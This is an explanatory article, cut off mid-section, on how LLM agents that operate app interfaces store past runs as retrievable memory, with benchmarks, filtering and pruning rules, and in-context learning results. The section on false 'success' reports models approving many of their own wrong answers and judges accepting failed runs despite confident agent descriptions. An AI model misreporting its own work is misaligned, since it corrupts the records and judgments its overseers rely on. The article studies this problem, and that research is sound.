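# Past interaction trajectories as memory for LLM agents that operate unfamiliar applications

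## What an agent does not know about an application

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to read an application's screen and to tap, type and scroll. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "turn on dark mode" or "find the cheapest train on Friday", and the agent tries to carry it out on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop computer. Earlier assistants such as Siri relied mostly on fixed rules and on programming interfaces that developers had to connect one by one. A GUI agent uses the same screen a person would, so in principle it can operate any application with a graphical interface.

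An agent often has to operate an application whose layout it does not know. It can read every label on the screen and still not know which menu contains the function it needs. One remedy is to keep records of earlier runs, search them for anything relevant to the new task, and add the results to the model's prompt while it plans. Researchers call this store of records the agent's memory. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The idea is much older than LLMs. In *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, a survey of agent memory, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point back to case-based reasoning, a classical AI method that solves a new problem by finding an old one and adapting its solution.

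### The agent loop

The agent captures the current screen, the model picks one action, the program performs that action on the device, and the screen changes. Then the loop starts again. It stops when the task is complete or when the agent hits a limit on the number of steps. Kong, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MapAgent*, write the choice of action at step t as

a_t = π(T, o_t, a_0 … a_{t−1})

Here T is the user's task, o_t is the observation at step t (what the agent can see of the screen), and a_0 … a_{t−1} are the actions it has taken so far. π is the policy, the rule that turns these inputs into the next action. In an LLM agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt. An observation may be just a screenshot, but on Android it often also includes a structured list of the buttons and fields, so the model can answer "tap element 7" instead of estimating coordinates.

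The record of the run up to step t is the trajectory:

h_t = {o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t}

The trajectory alternates screens and actions, from the first screen to the current one. It includes the old screens, which are not among the model's inputs in the formula for a_t. Without those screens, nobody could later work out which pages a run had passed through.

How much of this history the model sees is a design choice. It matters because an LLM is stateless (*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, 2026), so anything the model should take into account at step t has to be in the prompt at step t. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) show their agent only the last three screens and actions. They also give the policy an input, R_t, which holds steps retrieved from earlier runs. In this notation, the base agent is the same agent and model without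 R_t. Other designs, such as MapAgent, give the retrieved records to a planning step before the loop.

### Reading a screen and knowing an application

Choi and colleagues describe a case in LibreOffice Impress, a free presentation program. The task is to add the "dissolve" transition to the first slide, which is already selected. The transition settings are hidden behind a small tab in the right sidebar. The agent without memory understood what the user wanted, but it opened the Slide menu and clicked where it expected a transition submenu. It failed because it could not find the hidden settings.

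The guess was sensible. According to LibreOffice's *Getting Started Guide 25.2* (2025), Impress has a Slide menu and a Slide Show menu in addition to the menus common to the whole suite, and its sidebar has eight panels, or "decks". LibreOffice's *Slide Transition* help page gives View > Slide Transition as the menu route, but a tip further down the same page gives Slide > Slide Transition for applying one effect to several slides. Reasoning about the word "transition" can't determine which of these places is right in the version on the screen, so someone must have looked.

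In a successful run, the first screen, o_0, might show the selected slide. The agent clicks the Slide Transition icon in the sidebar (a_0), and o_1 shows the open deck. It then clicks "Dissolve" (a_1), and o_2 shows the result. The part useful for later tasks is a_0, the action path to the deck, which would also work for a user who wanted a different or slower effect. The agent would still have to choose the effect itself.

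An agent relies on both general skill (reading a screen, reasoning about a goal, clicking the right spot) and knowledge of the particular application. In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to test this knowledge separately. They drew red boxes around the relevant controls so that a model did not have to locate them, and asked 3,483 multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 292 applications. The questions cover what a control does, what state it is in, what a click or drag will cause, and which steps a task requires and in what order.

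Shi and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for operating GUIs, failed in all 32 attempts. Asked to add a note to a slide, it kept inserting comments and text boxes because it lacked the knowledge that the View button opens a notes pane. When the researchers put the missing knowledge into the prompt, the model completed the tasks it had kept failing. The effect was smaller across a whole benchmark of desktop tasks. The model completed 24.81% of them without help, 28.20% with a plan written by a person, and 30.79% with a plan written by o3, a stronger model from OpenAI. Even with o3's plans, about seven in ten tasks still failed. The human plans helped less than o3's, though the people who wrote them presumably knew how to do the tasks, so the way a plan spells out its steps seems to matter as well as the knowledge it contains.

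Shi and colleagues go further and call GUI knowledge necessary for success, though not sufficient. They turned 39 of their questions into practical tasks and found that no model completed a task after answering the matching question wrongly. But even after answering correctly, models completed the task at most 20% of the time, and two of the five never did. With so few successes overall, the lack of any after wrong answers is weak evidence that the knowledge is necessary.

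The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tested agents on desktop software in *OSWorld*, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. They attributed the difference mainly to inaccurate clicking and a lack of "operational knowledge". By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on a revised version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The agent in the Impress study ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that scored 18.3% without memory. A frontier model may well be able to find the transitions in Impress without memory. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, notes that its tasks use popular open-source applications, which people write about at length on the web. For the strongest models, an unfamiliar application is more likely to be a company's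 internal tool or an app whose layout recently changed.

### Where the missing knowledge can come from

Training is the obvious way to teach a model about an application. Shi and colleagues, however, think fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improve reasoning, planning and aim but add little new knowledge of interfaces. Their own results are mixed. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was trained from the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored higher than that model at ordering the steps of a task (55.34% against 48.87%) but lower at recognising what controls do (59.48% against 67.77%). The rise in OSWorld scores since 2024 also suggests that large-scale training teaches models a good deal about common software. The practical objection to training seems stronger, because retraining costs money, has to be repeated when the application changes, and is impossible for many users of commercial models.

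Where a manual exists, using it takes less effort. LibreOffice's guide would have directed the agent to the right deck. But manuals lag behind the software. According to a LibreOffice bug report, a help page on animating objects directs readers to Format > Animation, an entry that last existed in version 6.2.8.2. Newer versions have it under View.

An agent can also explore the application from scratch, trying controls until it finds the right one. This needs no preparation and always works with the current version. But it is slow, and in a live account a wrong tap can send a message or place an order. Kong and colleagues stress that it is also wasteful when the agent keeps no memory, because the agent repeats the same trial and error even for a page it has already reached.

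Memory stores what an agent found while exploring an application, without retraining the model. Because the store sits outside the model, an operator can swap it for each application, correct it, or delete it after a redesign. MapAgent keeps a separate collection of records for each app, so that a query about one app does not retrieve a search bar or an appearance setting from another. But a memory covers only the pages that earlier runs reached, and a recorded route can go out of date, just as a manual can. A developer can also put manual pages into the same store.

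### Memory across tasks and notes within one task

In this literature, "memory" can also mean information that an agent keeps for only one session. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this short-term memory and distinguishes it from long-term memory, which carries over from one session to the next. In one of its test tasks, the agent has to read apartment details on Apartments.com, look up company addresses through Bing, calculate commuting times in Citymapper and write up the comparison in Joplin, a note-taking app. The agent must remember the addresses until it uses them, but does not need them afterwards.

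Long-term memory would hold something else from the same run, such as where to find the route search in Citymapper, which is still useful when next week's task concerns a different address. Stored trajectories are a form of long-term memory. An agent may well need both kinds, since knowing how to reach the route search does not help if it has forgotten the address.

Guo and colleagues make a related distinction between memory and context. Context is whatever the model has in front of it now, while memory determines what is kept from earlier and when it returns to the context, so a retrieved screenshot is both.

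### Finding the right record

A store with thousands of records will not fit into a prompt, so the agent must pick out the few that are relevant. Matching words is unreliable because the user may write "dissolve effect between slides" where the record has "Slide Transition". Most systems therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or more, that represents a piece of text or an image. A separate trained model produces the embeddings so that items with similar meanings get similar lists.

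The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query q and a record v, it is

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction, so it is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

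In an invented example with three numbers per embedding, the query "add a dissolve transition to the first slide" has the embedding (2, 1, 0), whose length is √5, or about 2.24. The memory holds three records, each with an embedding of length 5.

| Record (invented) | Embedding | q · v | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide Transition deck | (4, 3, 0) | 11 | 0.98 |
| Animation deck | (3, 4, 0) | 10 | 0.89 |
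| Print dialog | (0, 3, 4) | 3 | 0.27 |

For the first record, the sum is 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 11, so the score is 11 / (2.24 × 5), or about 0.98. Retrieval then sorts the records by this score and takes the highest few, usually called the top k. MapAgent uses k = 3.

With k = 2, the agent in this example would get the right deck and also the Animation deck, which is wrong for this task because it controls how objects move within a slide. A high score means only that two descriptions are similar, not that the route in the record leads where the user wants to go or still exists. The model has to judge that once the records are in its prompt, where they can act as examples to follow (few-shot learning).

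### The benchmarks

Research on trajectory memory relies on a few test sets. In a live benchmark, the agent operates working software and is scored by its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. In a recorded benchmark, the agent sees stored screens from a human run and predicts the next action, so the usual score is the step success rate. A recorded test takes few resources to run and is repeatable, but it can mark a step as wrong when the agent has chosen another valid route. The sizes below come from Xie and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, except those for SPA-Bench, which come from *SPA-Bench* (2024), and AndroidWorld, which come from Shi and colleagues.

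- MiniWoB++: 125 short tasks on simple live web pages built for testing, such as filling in a form.
- Mind2Web: 2,350 recorded tasks on real websites.
- AITW (Android in the Wild): about 30,000 recorded phone tasks.
- SPA-Bench: 340 live phone tasks in 39 English and 29 Chinese apps, 40 of which run across several apps.
- AndroidWorld: 116 live tasks in 20 Android apps.
- OSWorld: 369 live desktop tasks, including some that span several applications.

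All six are old for this field. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the last of them, describes the original's tasks as mostly short and narrow. The new version has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reports on its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page that the model scored 72.6% on it.

Memory is also difficult to test. In the existing benchmarks that Liu and colleagues examined, only 5.2% to 11.8% of tasks depended on memory, and none measured learning across sessions. A researcher who adds a memory to an agent and runs it on such a benchmark has to decide what the memory contains before the first task begins. Scores can differ greatly depending on whether it contains runs of nearly the same tasks or unrelated runs in the same app.

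## Collecting trajectories and choosing which to keep

A developer can fill a memory by having people demonstrate tasks, by letting an agent explore the application in advance, or by saving the runs an agent makes during its ordinary work. Demonstrations take up people's time but mostly contain sensible steps. Exploration takes little human effort and can reach pages that no user has asked about yet, though much of it is aimless. Saved runs reflect what users want, but some of them went wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing. The developer therefore needs a rule for which runs to keep, and a poor rule can make the agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

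### Early exploration of phone apps

*AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared exploration with demonstration using GPT-4. When exploring, the agent gets a task, taps a control, compares the screenshots before and after, and writes down what the control does. If it uses the same control again, it revises the note. It backs out of pages that have little to do with the app, such as advertisements, and stops after at most 40 steps. With demonstrations, a person does the task and the agent makes notes only on the controls the person used. Both methods produce a document about controls, and the agent later reads the notes for whichever screen it is on.

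On 45 tasks in nine apps, the agent succeeded 48.9% of the time without notes, 73.3% with notes from its own exploration, 84.4% with notes from demonstrations and 95.6% with a human-written manual. Demonstrations beat exploration by only five tasks, which is weak evidence that they are better, but the gain over having no notes is much larger. A successor, *AppAgent v2* (2024), added simple filtering. When the agent judges an action irrelevant to the task, it goes back and adds the action to a list of useless ones, which is then given to the model.

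*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) explores an app without being given a task. A program clicks through the app at random for half an hour to an hour and records which screen each click leads to. For each control on those screens, an LLM then describes the task a user could complete by pressing it. The memory stores this description with the clicks that lead to the control from the app's first screen. In a calendar app, for example, the button that deletes all events is on the settings screen, which is reached through "More options". Neither label suggests deleting anything, but a request to remove all events matches the button's description, so the agent gets a hint beside "More options" about what it leads to.

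Writing the task after the run removes the need to judge whether the run succeeded, because the clicks did lead to the button. The LLM may still misjudge what the button does. A bigger limitation is that the automatically collected records contain only clicks and ticked boxes, so they give no examples of typing.

With GPT-4, AutoDroid completed 71.3% of 158 tasks in 13 open-source Android apps, 39.7 percentage points more than an earlier LLM-based system. A task counted as complete if every action matched the one a person had recorded. Memory accounts for only part of that lead, because AutoDroid also cut the average number of choices per screen from 36.4 to 13.2. When Wen and colleagues tested AutoDroid with and without memory, they found that memory raised the completion rate much more than the accuracy of single steps. They attribute this difference to memory mattering at a few steps,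 like the calendar menu, on which the whole task depends.

MapAgent also turns earlier runs into records of single pages. The quality of a run matters more when it is kept whole, because a model given the complete run may copy its detours too.

### Exploring with a critic

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *EchoTrail-GUI*, have one model explore and a second score the runs, and store only those that score well. The explorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a screenshot with numbered controls and no task. According to the prompts in the supplement, it should spend the first two steps trying whatever is new to it and be working towards a definite goal from the fifth step on. Once it has a goal, it may not go back to browsing. In one run it pressed a plus button to see what would happen, chose "Task" from the menu that opened, and then decided to create a task. It entered the title "Weekly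 Sync Meeting", added a description, saved the task and reopened it to check.

The explorer stops when it reaches its goal, returns to the start page, encounters an error or has taken 30 steps. As it runs, it receives good and bad examples from a temporary store of recent runs to help it avoid repeating mistakes. In the mapping app OsmAnd and the media player VLC, the share of high-quality runs rose by nearly 20 percentage points during exploration.

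As in AutoDroid, an LLM infers the purpose of each run afterwards and writes a one-sentence task description. The critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then scores the run from 1 to 5. A run that did not complete its task gets 1. A run that did gets 5 if it took the shortest path, 4 if it had a minor inefficiency such as one redundant action, and 3 or 2 if it was less efficient. Only runs that score at least 4 enter the permanent memory. This excludes many successful runs, which makes sense because another model will imitate the ones that are kept.

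The system stores each run as text, with a description of every screen, what the explorer intended and what it did. The finished memory has 4,143 runs from 25 apps, averaging 4.8 steps each. For a new task, the agent retrieves the two closest runs by combining embedding similarity and word matching.

Li and colleagues tested the memory on AndroidWorld and on AndroidLab, another set of live Android tasks.

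| Benchmark | Model | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | GPT-4o | 34.5% | 51.7% |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.0% | 46.6% |
| AndroidLab | GPT-4o | 31.2% | 48.1% |
| AndroidLab | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23.9% | 37.5% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no training, though not quite as large as Li and colleagues claim. They write that memory more than doubled Qwen's success rate on AndroidLab, but their own figures show a rise of 57%. Two features of the set-up probably helped. The explorer is a newer model than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was learning from another model's experience. The explorer had also practised in apps from AndroidWorld, and the tasks it inferred overlapped heavily with AndroidLab's test tasks. Li and colleagues reasonably present this overlap as a sign that the exploration was realistic, but it also means that the memory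 held runs of tasks similar to the test tasks.

To see what the critic contributes, Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran Qwen on AndroidWorld again. In this comparison, Qwen scored 34.1% without memory, 31.0% with a memory that the critic had not filtered, and 46.6% with the full system. The evidence that filtering helps is much stronger than the evidence for their conclusion that low-quality memories are worse than none. Filtering the memory gained about 18 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, while adding an unfiltered memory lost fewer than four, which could easily be noise. Most of the full system's benefit came on easy tasks, where success rose from 46.7% to 65.6%. On hard tasks it rose from 13.2% to 15.8%.

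The critic reads the explorer's written log, not the screenshots, so if the explorer misreads a screen, the critic receives the same misreading. *UI-Mate* (2026) uses a stricter check to select training runs. Its judge splits the instruction into separate deliverables, looks for evidence of each one in the screens and actions, and keeps the run only if it finds evidence for all of them, however confidently the agent describes what it did.

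Strict judging discards many runs. For *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), again to collect training data, an automatic judge passed 2,959 of 5,293 phone runs (56%). Judges also accept some failed runs. *OS-Themis* (2026) divides the judging among several LLM agents. When one of them, the verifier, was removed, only 77.2% of the accepted runs had really succeeded (the judge's precision), so nearly a quarter were failures.

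### Growing a store from successful runs

When the environment reports whether a task succeeded, there is little need to judge the trajectory separately. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) used three such environments, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In InterCode-SQL the agent writes database queries, and in Wordcraft it combines elements to make new ones.

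For ALFWorld, the store began with 18 successful runs provided by people. The agent then attempted 3,500 training tasks, retrieving the most similar runs at each decision, and added every successful run to the store. It left out failed runs because they usually mix good and bad steps, and the agent can't easily tell which to imitate. On 134 separate test tasks, success rose from 73% with the original 18 runs to 89% with the grown store. Keeping the original 18 runs but replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o gave 88%.

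Sarukkai and colleagues then tried two ways of pruning. The first works on whole stores. Five copies of the agent each build their own, and after 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on tasks, a copy of the best-performing store replaces the worst. The second rates single runs by what happened when the agent used them as examples. For a stored run τ, the rating is

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

where the sums go over the tasks in which the agent retrieved τ, fᵢ is how many times it did so during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not. Suppose the agent retrieved a run four times in one task and once in another, both of which succeeded, and five times in a third, which failed. The rating is then (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 5) = 0.5, although two of the three tasks went well. For each training task, the final store keeps only the run with the highest rating.

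| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| + replacing weak stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| + keeping the best-rated runs | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| + both | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Collecting successful runs raised the ALFWorld score by 16 points, and pruning added another four. The 93% score varied by three points either way across five trials, so the gain from pruning is uncertain. Pruning needs a lot of data. After only 100 training tasks, the store with both kinds of pruning scored 81%, against 84% for the one with neither. Pruning also requires five times as many runs to build the store, because five agents have to attempt every task.

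The rating is informative, however, because stores built from the worst-rated successful runs did less well on ALFWorld and Wordcraft than stores built from the best-rated ones. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that some runs succeed despite bad decisions, which later runs then repeat. Even a correct "success" label therefore doesn't guarantee a good example. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several other studies which find or argue that errors, noise and luck can get into the memories agents write for themselves.

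Starting with human examples also helped in Wordcraft, the only environment where the researchers tried leaving them out. An agent that started with an empty store kept improving, but after 4,000 training tasks it still had not caught up with the agent that started with examples.

### Adding and deleting records

The most systematic comparison of rules for adding and deleting comes from Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies network attacks from data about the traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under one of four rules:

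- Fixed: add nothing.
- Add all: store every run.
- LLM filter: store a run if a language model approves it. For EHRAgent, this was simply the agent's own signal that it had finished.
- Ground-truth filter: store a run only if its result agrees closely enough with the known answer. This stands in for a careful human reviewer.

The table gives the success rate or accuracy, with the final number of records in brackets.

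| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add all | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| LLM filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Ground-truth filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Storing everything was the worst choice for all three agents, though the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT Agent. The LLM filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver did worse with it than with the fixed store. EHRAgent's gain is surprising because more than half of the records its filter added must have been wrong. The filter added about 1,780 records, but EHRAgent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 tasks correctly (31.4%).

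Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call the experience-following property. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the recorded output. As the store grows, close matches become more common and the agent follows them more closely. This property makes a store of good runs useful, but it also has two unwelcome consequences.

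One is error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a wrong run, makes a similar mistake and stores the result, which later tasks then retrieve. To measure this, the researchers also ran a version of AgentDriver that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct outputs in place of the stored ones. With the add-all rule and the LLM filter, the original agent fell increasingly behind the corrected version. With the ground-truth filter, it started behind but had caught up after roughly 2,000 tasks.

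The other problem is misaligned experience replay, where some records look like a good match for the current task but offer little guidance because the agent's output is quite unlike the recorded one. Even a record that is entirely correct for its own task can be wrong for the next. In *DeltaReplay* (2026), replaying recorded phone actions unchanged solved only 9.1% of tasks built from the same template.

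Deletion is meant to clear out such records. Periodic deletion removes a record that the agent has hardly retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. For EHRAgent, this meant no retrievals in 200 tasks. History-based deletion looks at records that the agent has retrieved about five times or more, and removes those whose tasks turned out badly on average. Combined deletion uses both tests. (The paper's formula multiplies the two conditions, which would delete only records that fail both. But the combined rule left smaller stores than either rule alone, so in practice it seems to have deleted records that failed one.)

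With the ground-truth filter judging both additions and deletions, the results were as follows.

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Periodic deletion removed at least 60% of the records and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, so most records added little. History-based deletion improved all three agents, but its benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. When the LLM filter judged which tasks had gone badly, the same rule lowered AgentDriver from 37.0% to 34.0% and the CIC-IoT Agent from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because it deleted good records. Deleting by frequency of use looks safer when only an unreliable judge is available.

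None of these agents operates an application's interface, so applying the findings to GUI agents is an inference. EHRAgent's code and AgentDriver's path are outputs that can be copied more or less whole. A GUI agent sees a new screen after every step and has a chance to notice that a recorded route has gone wrong, which might make it less prone to copying errors. But EchoTrail-GUI's result without the critic is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' findings, and a GUI agent that follows a wrong record may change something in the app before it notices the error. The advice to filter trajectories before storing them probably applies to GUI agents too, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

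### Why a false "success" lasts

In everyday use there is no known answer to check against, so an LLM usually has to decide whether a run succeeded. Rejecting a good run leaves one record out of the memory, but if the LLM accepts a bad one, the agent may retrieve it every time a similar task comes up.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens, though again not with GUI agents. When models graded their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers then studied an agent that writes database queries, grades them itself and sees the grades when it retrieves old queries. They describe what happens to its memory with a small model. Let p be the share of trusted records that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate rises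 with p:

e(p) = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is the error rate when the trusted records are all correct, and κ measures how strongly wrong records mislead the agent. If the grader approves a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a right one with probability s, the share of wrong answers among newly trusted records is

q(p) = e(p)ℓ / (e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s)

and the store settles where q(p) = p. The measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If wrong records had no influence on later answers (κ = 0), the formula would give 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.61), so 28% of trusted records would be wrong. With the measured κ it gives 45%. The actual figure was 42%, so the feedback from old errors to new ones made the store about half as bad again as the grader's leniency alone would have.

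Asking a stronger model to regrade the records helped little, because it tended to misjudge the same answers. Evidence from outside the model worked better. Asadolahi and colleagues marked a record as untrustworthy if its query crashed, returned nothing when an answer was expected, or contained a name that did not appear in the question. The agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% after this repair. Self-graded memory therefore still helped here despite its false labels, but less than half as much as the repaired memory. A GUI agent could similarly check the app itself, for example by reopening the settings page to see whether the switch is on.

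### Private data in stored screens

A user's phone screen may show messages, contacts, bank balances or calendar entries. An agent that sends its screens to a cloud model already exposes this information once. If the screens are also saved in memory, the information remains after the session ends and may appear in the prompt for an unrelated task months later, or for another user if several people share the memory.

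AutoDroid filters the prompts it sends, replacing names, phone numbers and email addresses with invented ones and restoring the originals when the answer comes back. In five apps, including contacts, text messages and the calendar, this lowered the completion rate from 75.4% to 69.9%. The same filter could clean records before they enter the memory, but it works on text, and screenshots are harder to clean. Storing text instead of images, as EchoTrail-GUI does, makes filtering easier, but a description of a page of expenses can still list the expenses.

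A simple remedy for exploration is to use a test account with made-up data, which also keeps the agent from deleting or sending something real. AutoDroid asks the user to confirm risky actions, but Wen and colleagues found that it recognised only 80.5% of them. A test account doesn't help with demonstrations on a person's own phone or runs saved from daily use, which best reflect what the user wants done.

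## Whole trajectories as few-shot examples

The simplest way to use a stored run is to copy all of it into the prompt, before the new task and the current screen. The model then continues as if the new task were the next in a series. This requires no training, because language models can follow a pattern they have seen only in their prompt.

### In-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. A prompt for translation might contain several English sentences, each with its French version, and then one more English sentence for the model to translate. They called this in-context learning and tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge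 questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Larger models often gained more from examples than smaller ones.

The weights were the same each time. If θ stands for the weights, x for the task and the current screen, and e for an example, an agent without memory chooses its next action a from the probabilities

p_θ(a | x)

and an agent with the example chooses from

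p_θ(a | e, x)

Only the part to the right of the bar has changed.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or only recognises one from its training. The difference matters for an agent in unfamiliar software, because an example that only helps the model recall its training cannot give it the location of a hidden menu.

An exemplar, a worked example placed in the prompt, can help an agent in several ways. One run is enough to show the format, for example that an action must be written as "click(7)" and not "press the seventh button". An exemplar also shows what kind of action is suitable, such as picking a date from a calendar instead of typing it. And it can contain facts about the application that are neither in the weights nor visible on the screen, such as which small sidebar tab contains the transition settings in Impress. Any run in the right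 notation shows the format, but only a run that reached the right page can show where the tab is. When scores rise after a researcher adds exemplars, we can't tell from the rise alone which of these helped.

### Examples with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what models learn from examples by replacing the correct labels with random ones. The tasks were multiple choice and classification, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, and each prompt contained 16 examples. Across six models, each used in two ways, and up to 26 datasets, random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

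The researchers also tried making every label wrong, with two models on both kinds of task. In three of the four cases, the model kept at least 92% of the benefit of the examples. In the fourth, GPT-J did nearly 10% worse at classification, though still better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that the models could already tell a positive sentence from a negative one, and that the examples mainly showed them what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

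Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that how much wrong labels hurt performance depends on the set-up, including the wording of the prompt and the size of the model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels, so that every positive example was labelled "negative". The researchers still graded answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should score below chance. Large models did, while GPT-3 models only fell to chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) adds that instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, weakens the ability to follow flipped labels. Further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

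*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) claims that small models cannot learn a flipped mapping from examples. On two sets of film reviews, about 52% of their answers matched the flipped labels, which is roughly what guessing would give. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite. The 52% figure is better evidence, and it resembles the GPT-3 result.

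For agents, these findings suggest that a more capable model is more likely to follow a retrieved run even when it contradicts the model's expectations. This helps when the model has guessed wrong about a menu, but does harm when the retrieved run is wrong.

### Why wrong steps should cost more

In the classification tasks, a model could ignore a wrong label and rely on what it already knew. An agent that doesn't know where a function is has much less knowledge to rely on, so if the record gives the wrong menu, the agent will probably look there. A random label is also right fairly often when there are only two or three to choose from, whereas a screen may have dozens of controls, few of which lead to the goal. A wrong click changes the next screen, so one error can make the rest of the recorded path useless. Agents also tend to reproduce the output of a closely matching record, which is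 called the experience-following property and is another reason to expect wrong steps to be harmful.

The most direct test would corrupt the actions in stored runs and leave everything else alone, but researchers more often compare relevant runs with irrelevant ones. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, through their APIs rather than their screens. Giving the agent the stored run of the most similar task raised its score by 29 points over giving it no example. Giving it the same fixed run for every task raised the score by about 13. Since the fixed run already shows the format and general way of working, the other 16 points presumably come from content that fits the task. This split is rough because a person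 wrote the fixed run and an agent produced the others.

Relevant runs also made the agent more consistent than the fixed run did. On Gupta and colleagues' measures, they improved reliability across repeated attempts at the same task by 20.8 points and robustness across variations of the same task by 23.2 points.

Exemplars can also fail to help a very strong model. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 78 of 340 robot-control trials without a demonstration, 61 with a demonstration made of images and hand positions, and 44 with one in text. One possible explanation in the paper is that the model understood the tasks but moved too imprecisely, though the format or length of the demonstrations may be the cause instead. Exemplars might likewise not help a GUI agent that keeps missing small buttons, since knowing which buttons to click does not make its clicks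 more accurate.

### Synapse

*Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the purest version of an agent that learns from whole runs. It is old for this field, ran mainly on GPT-3.5, and read web pages as HTML rather than screenshots. But its parts are easy to separate, and the researchers tested it on websites increasingly unlike those in its memory.

The first part shortens each page, because the HTML of a single page could fill the whole prompt. For simple pages, the prompt contains examples of raw pages with short versions, and the model shortens the new page in the same way. For a very long page, such as a list of flights, the model writes a small program that extracts the relevant fact. On Mind2Web, the set of recorded tasks on real websites, Zheng and colleagues used an existing model to rank the elements of the current page by relevance and kept only the top five, where an earlier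 agent, MindAct, kept 50. The element the agent needed was among the top 50 on 86% of pages, but among the top five on only 53%. This limited the possible score, since an agent can hardly choose an element it doesn't see, but step success still rose, perhaps because the model had fewer distractions.

The second part is the exemplar itself, which has the form

⟨task, observation, action, …, observation, action⟩

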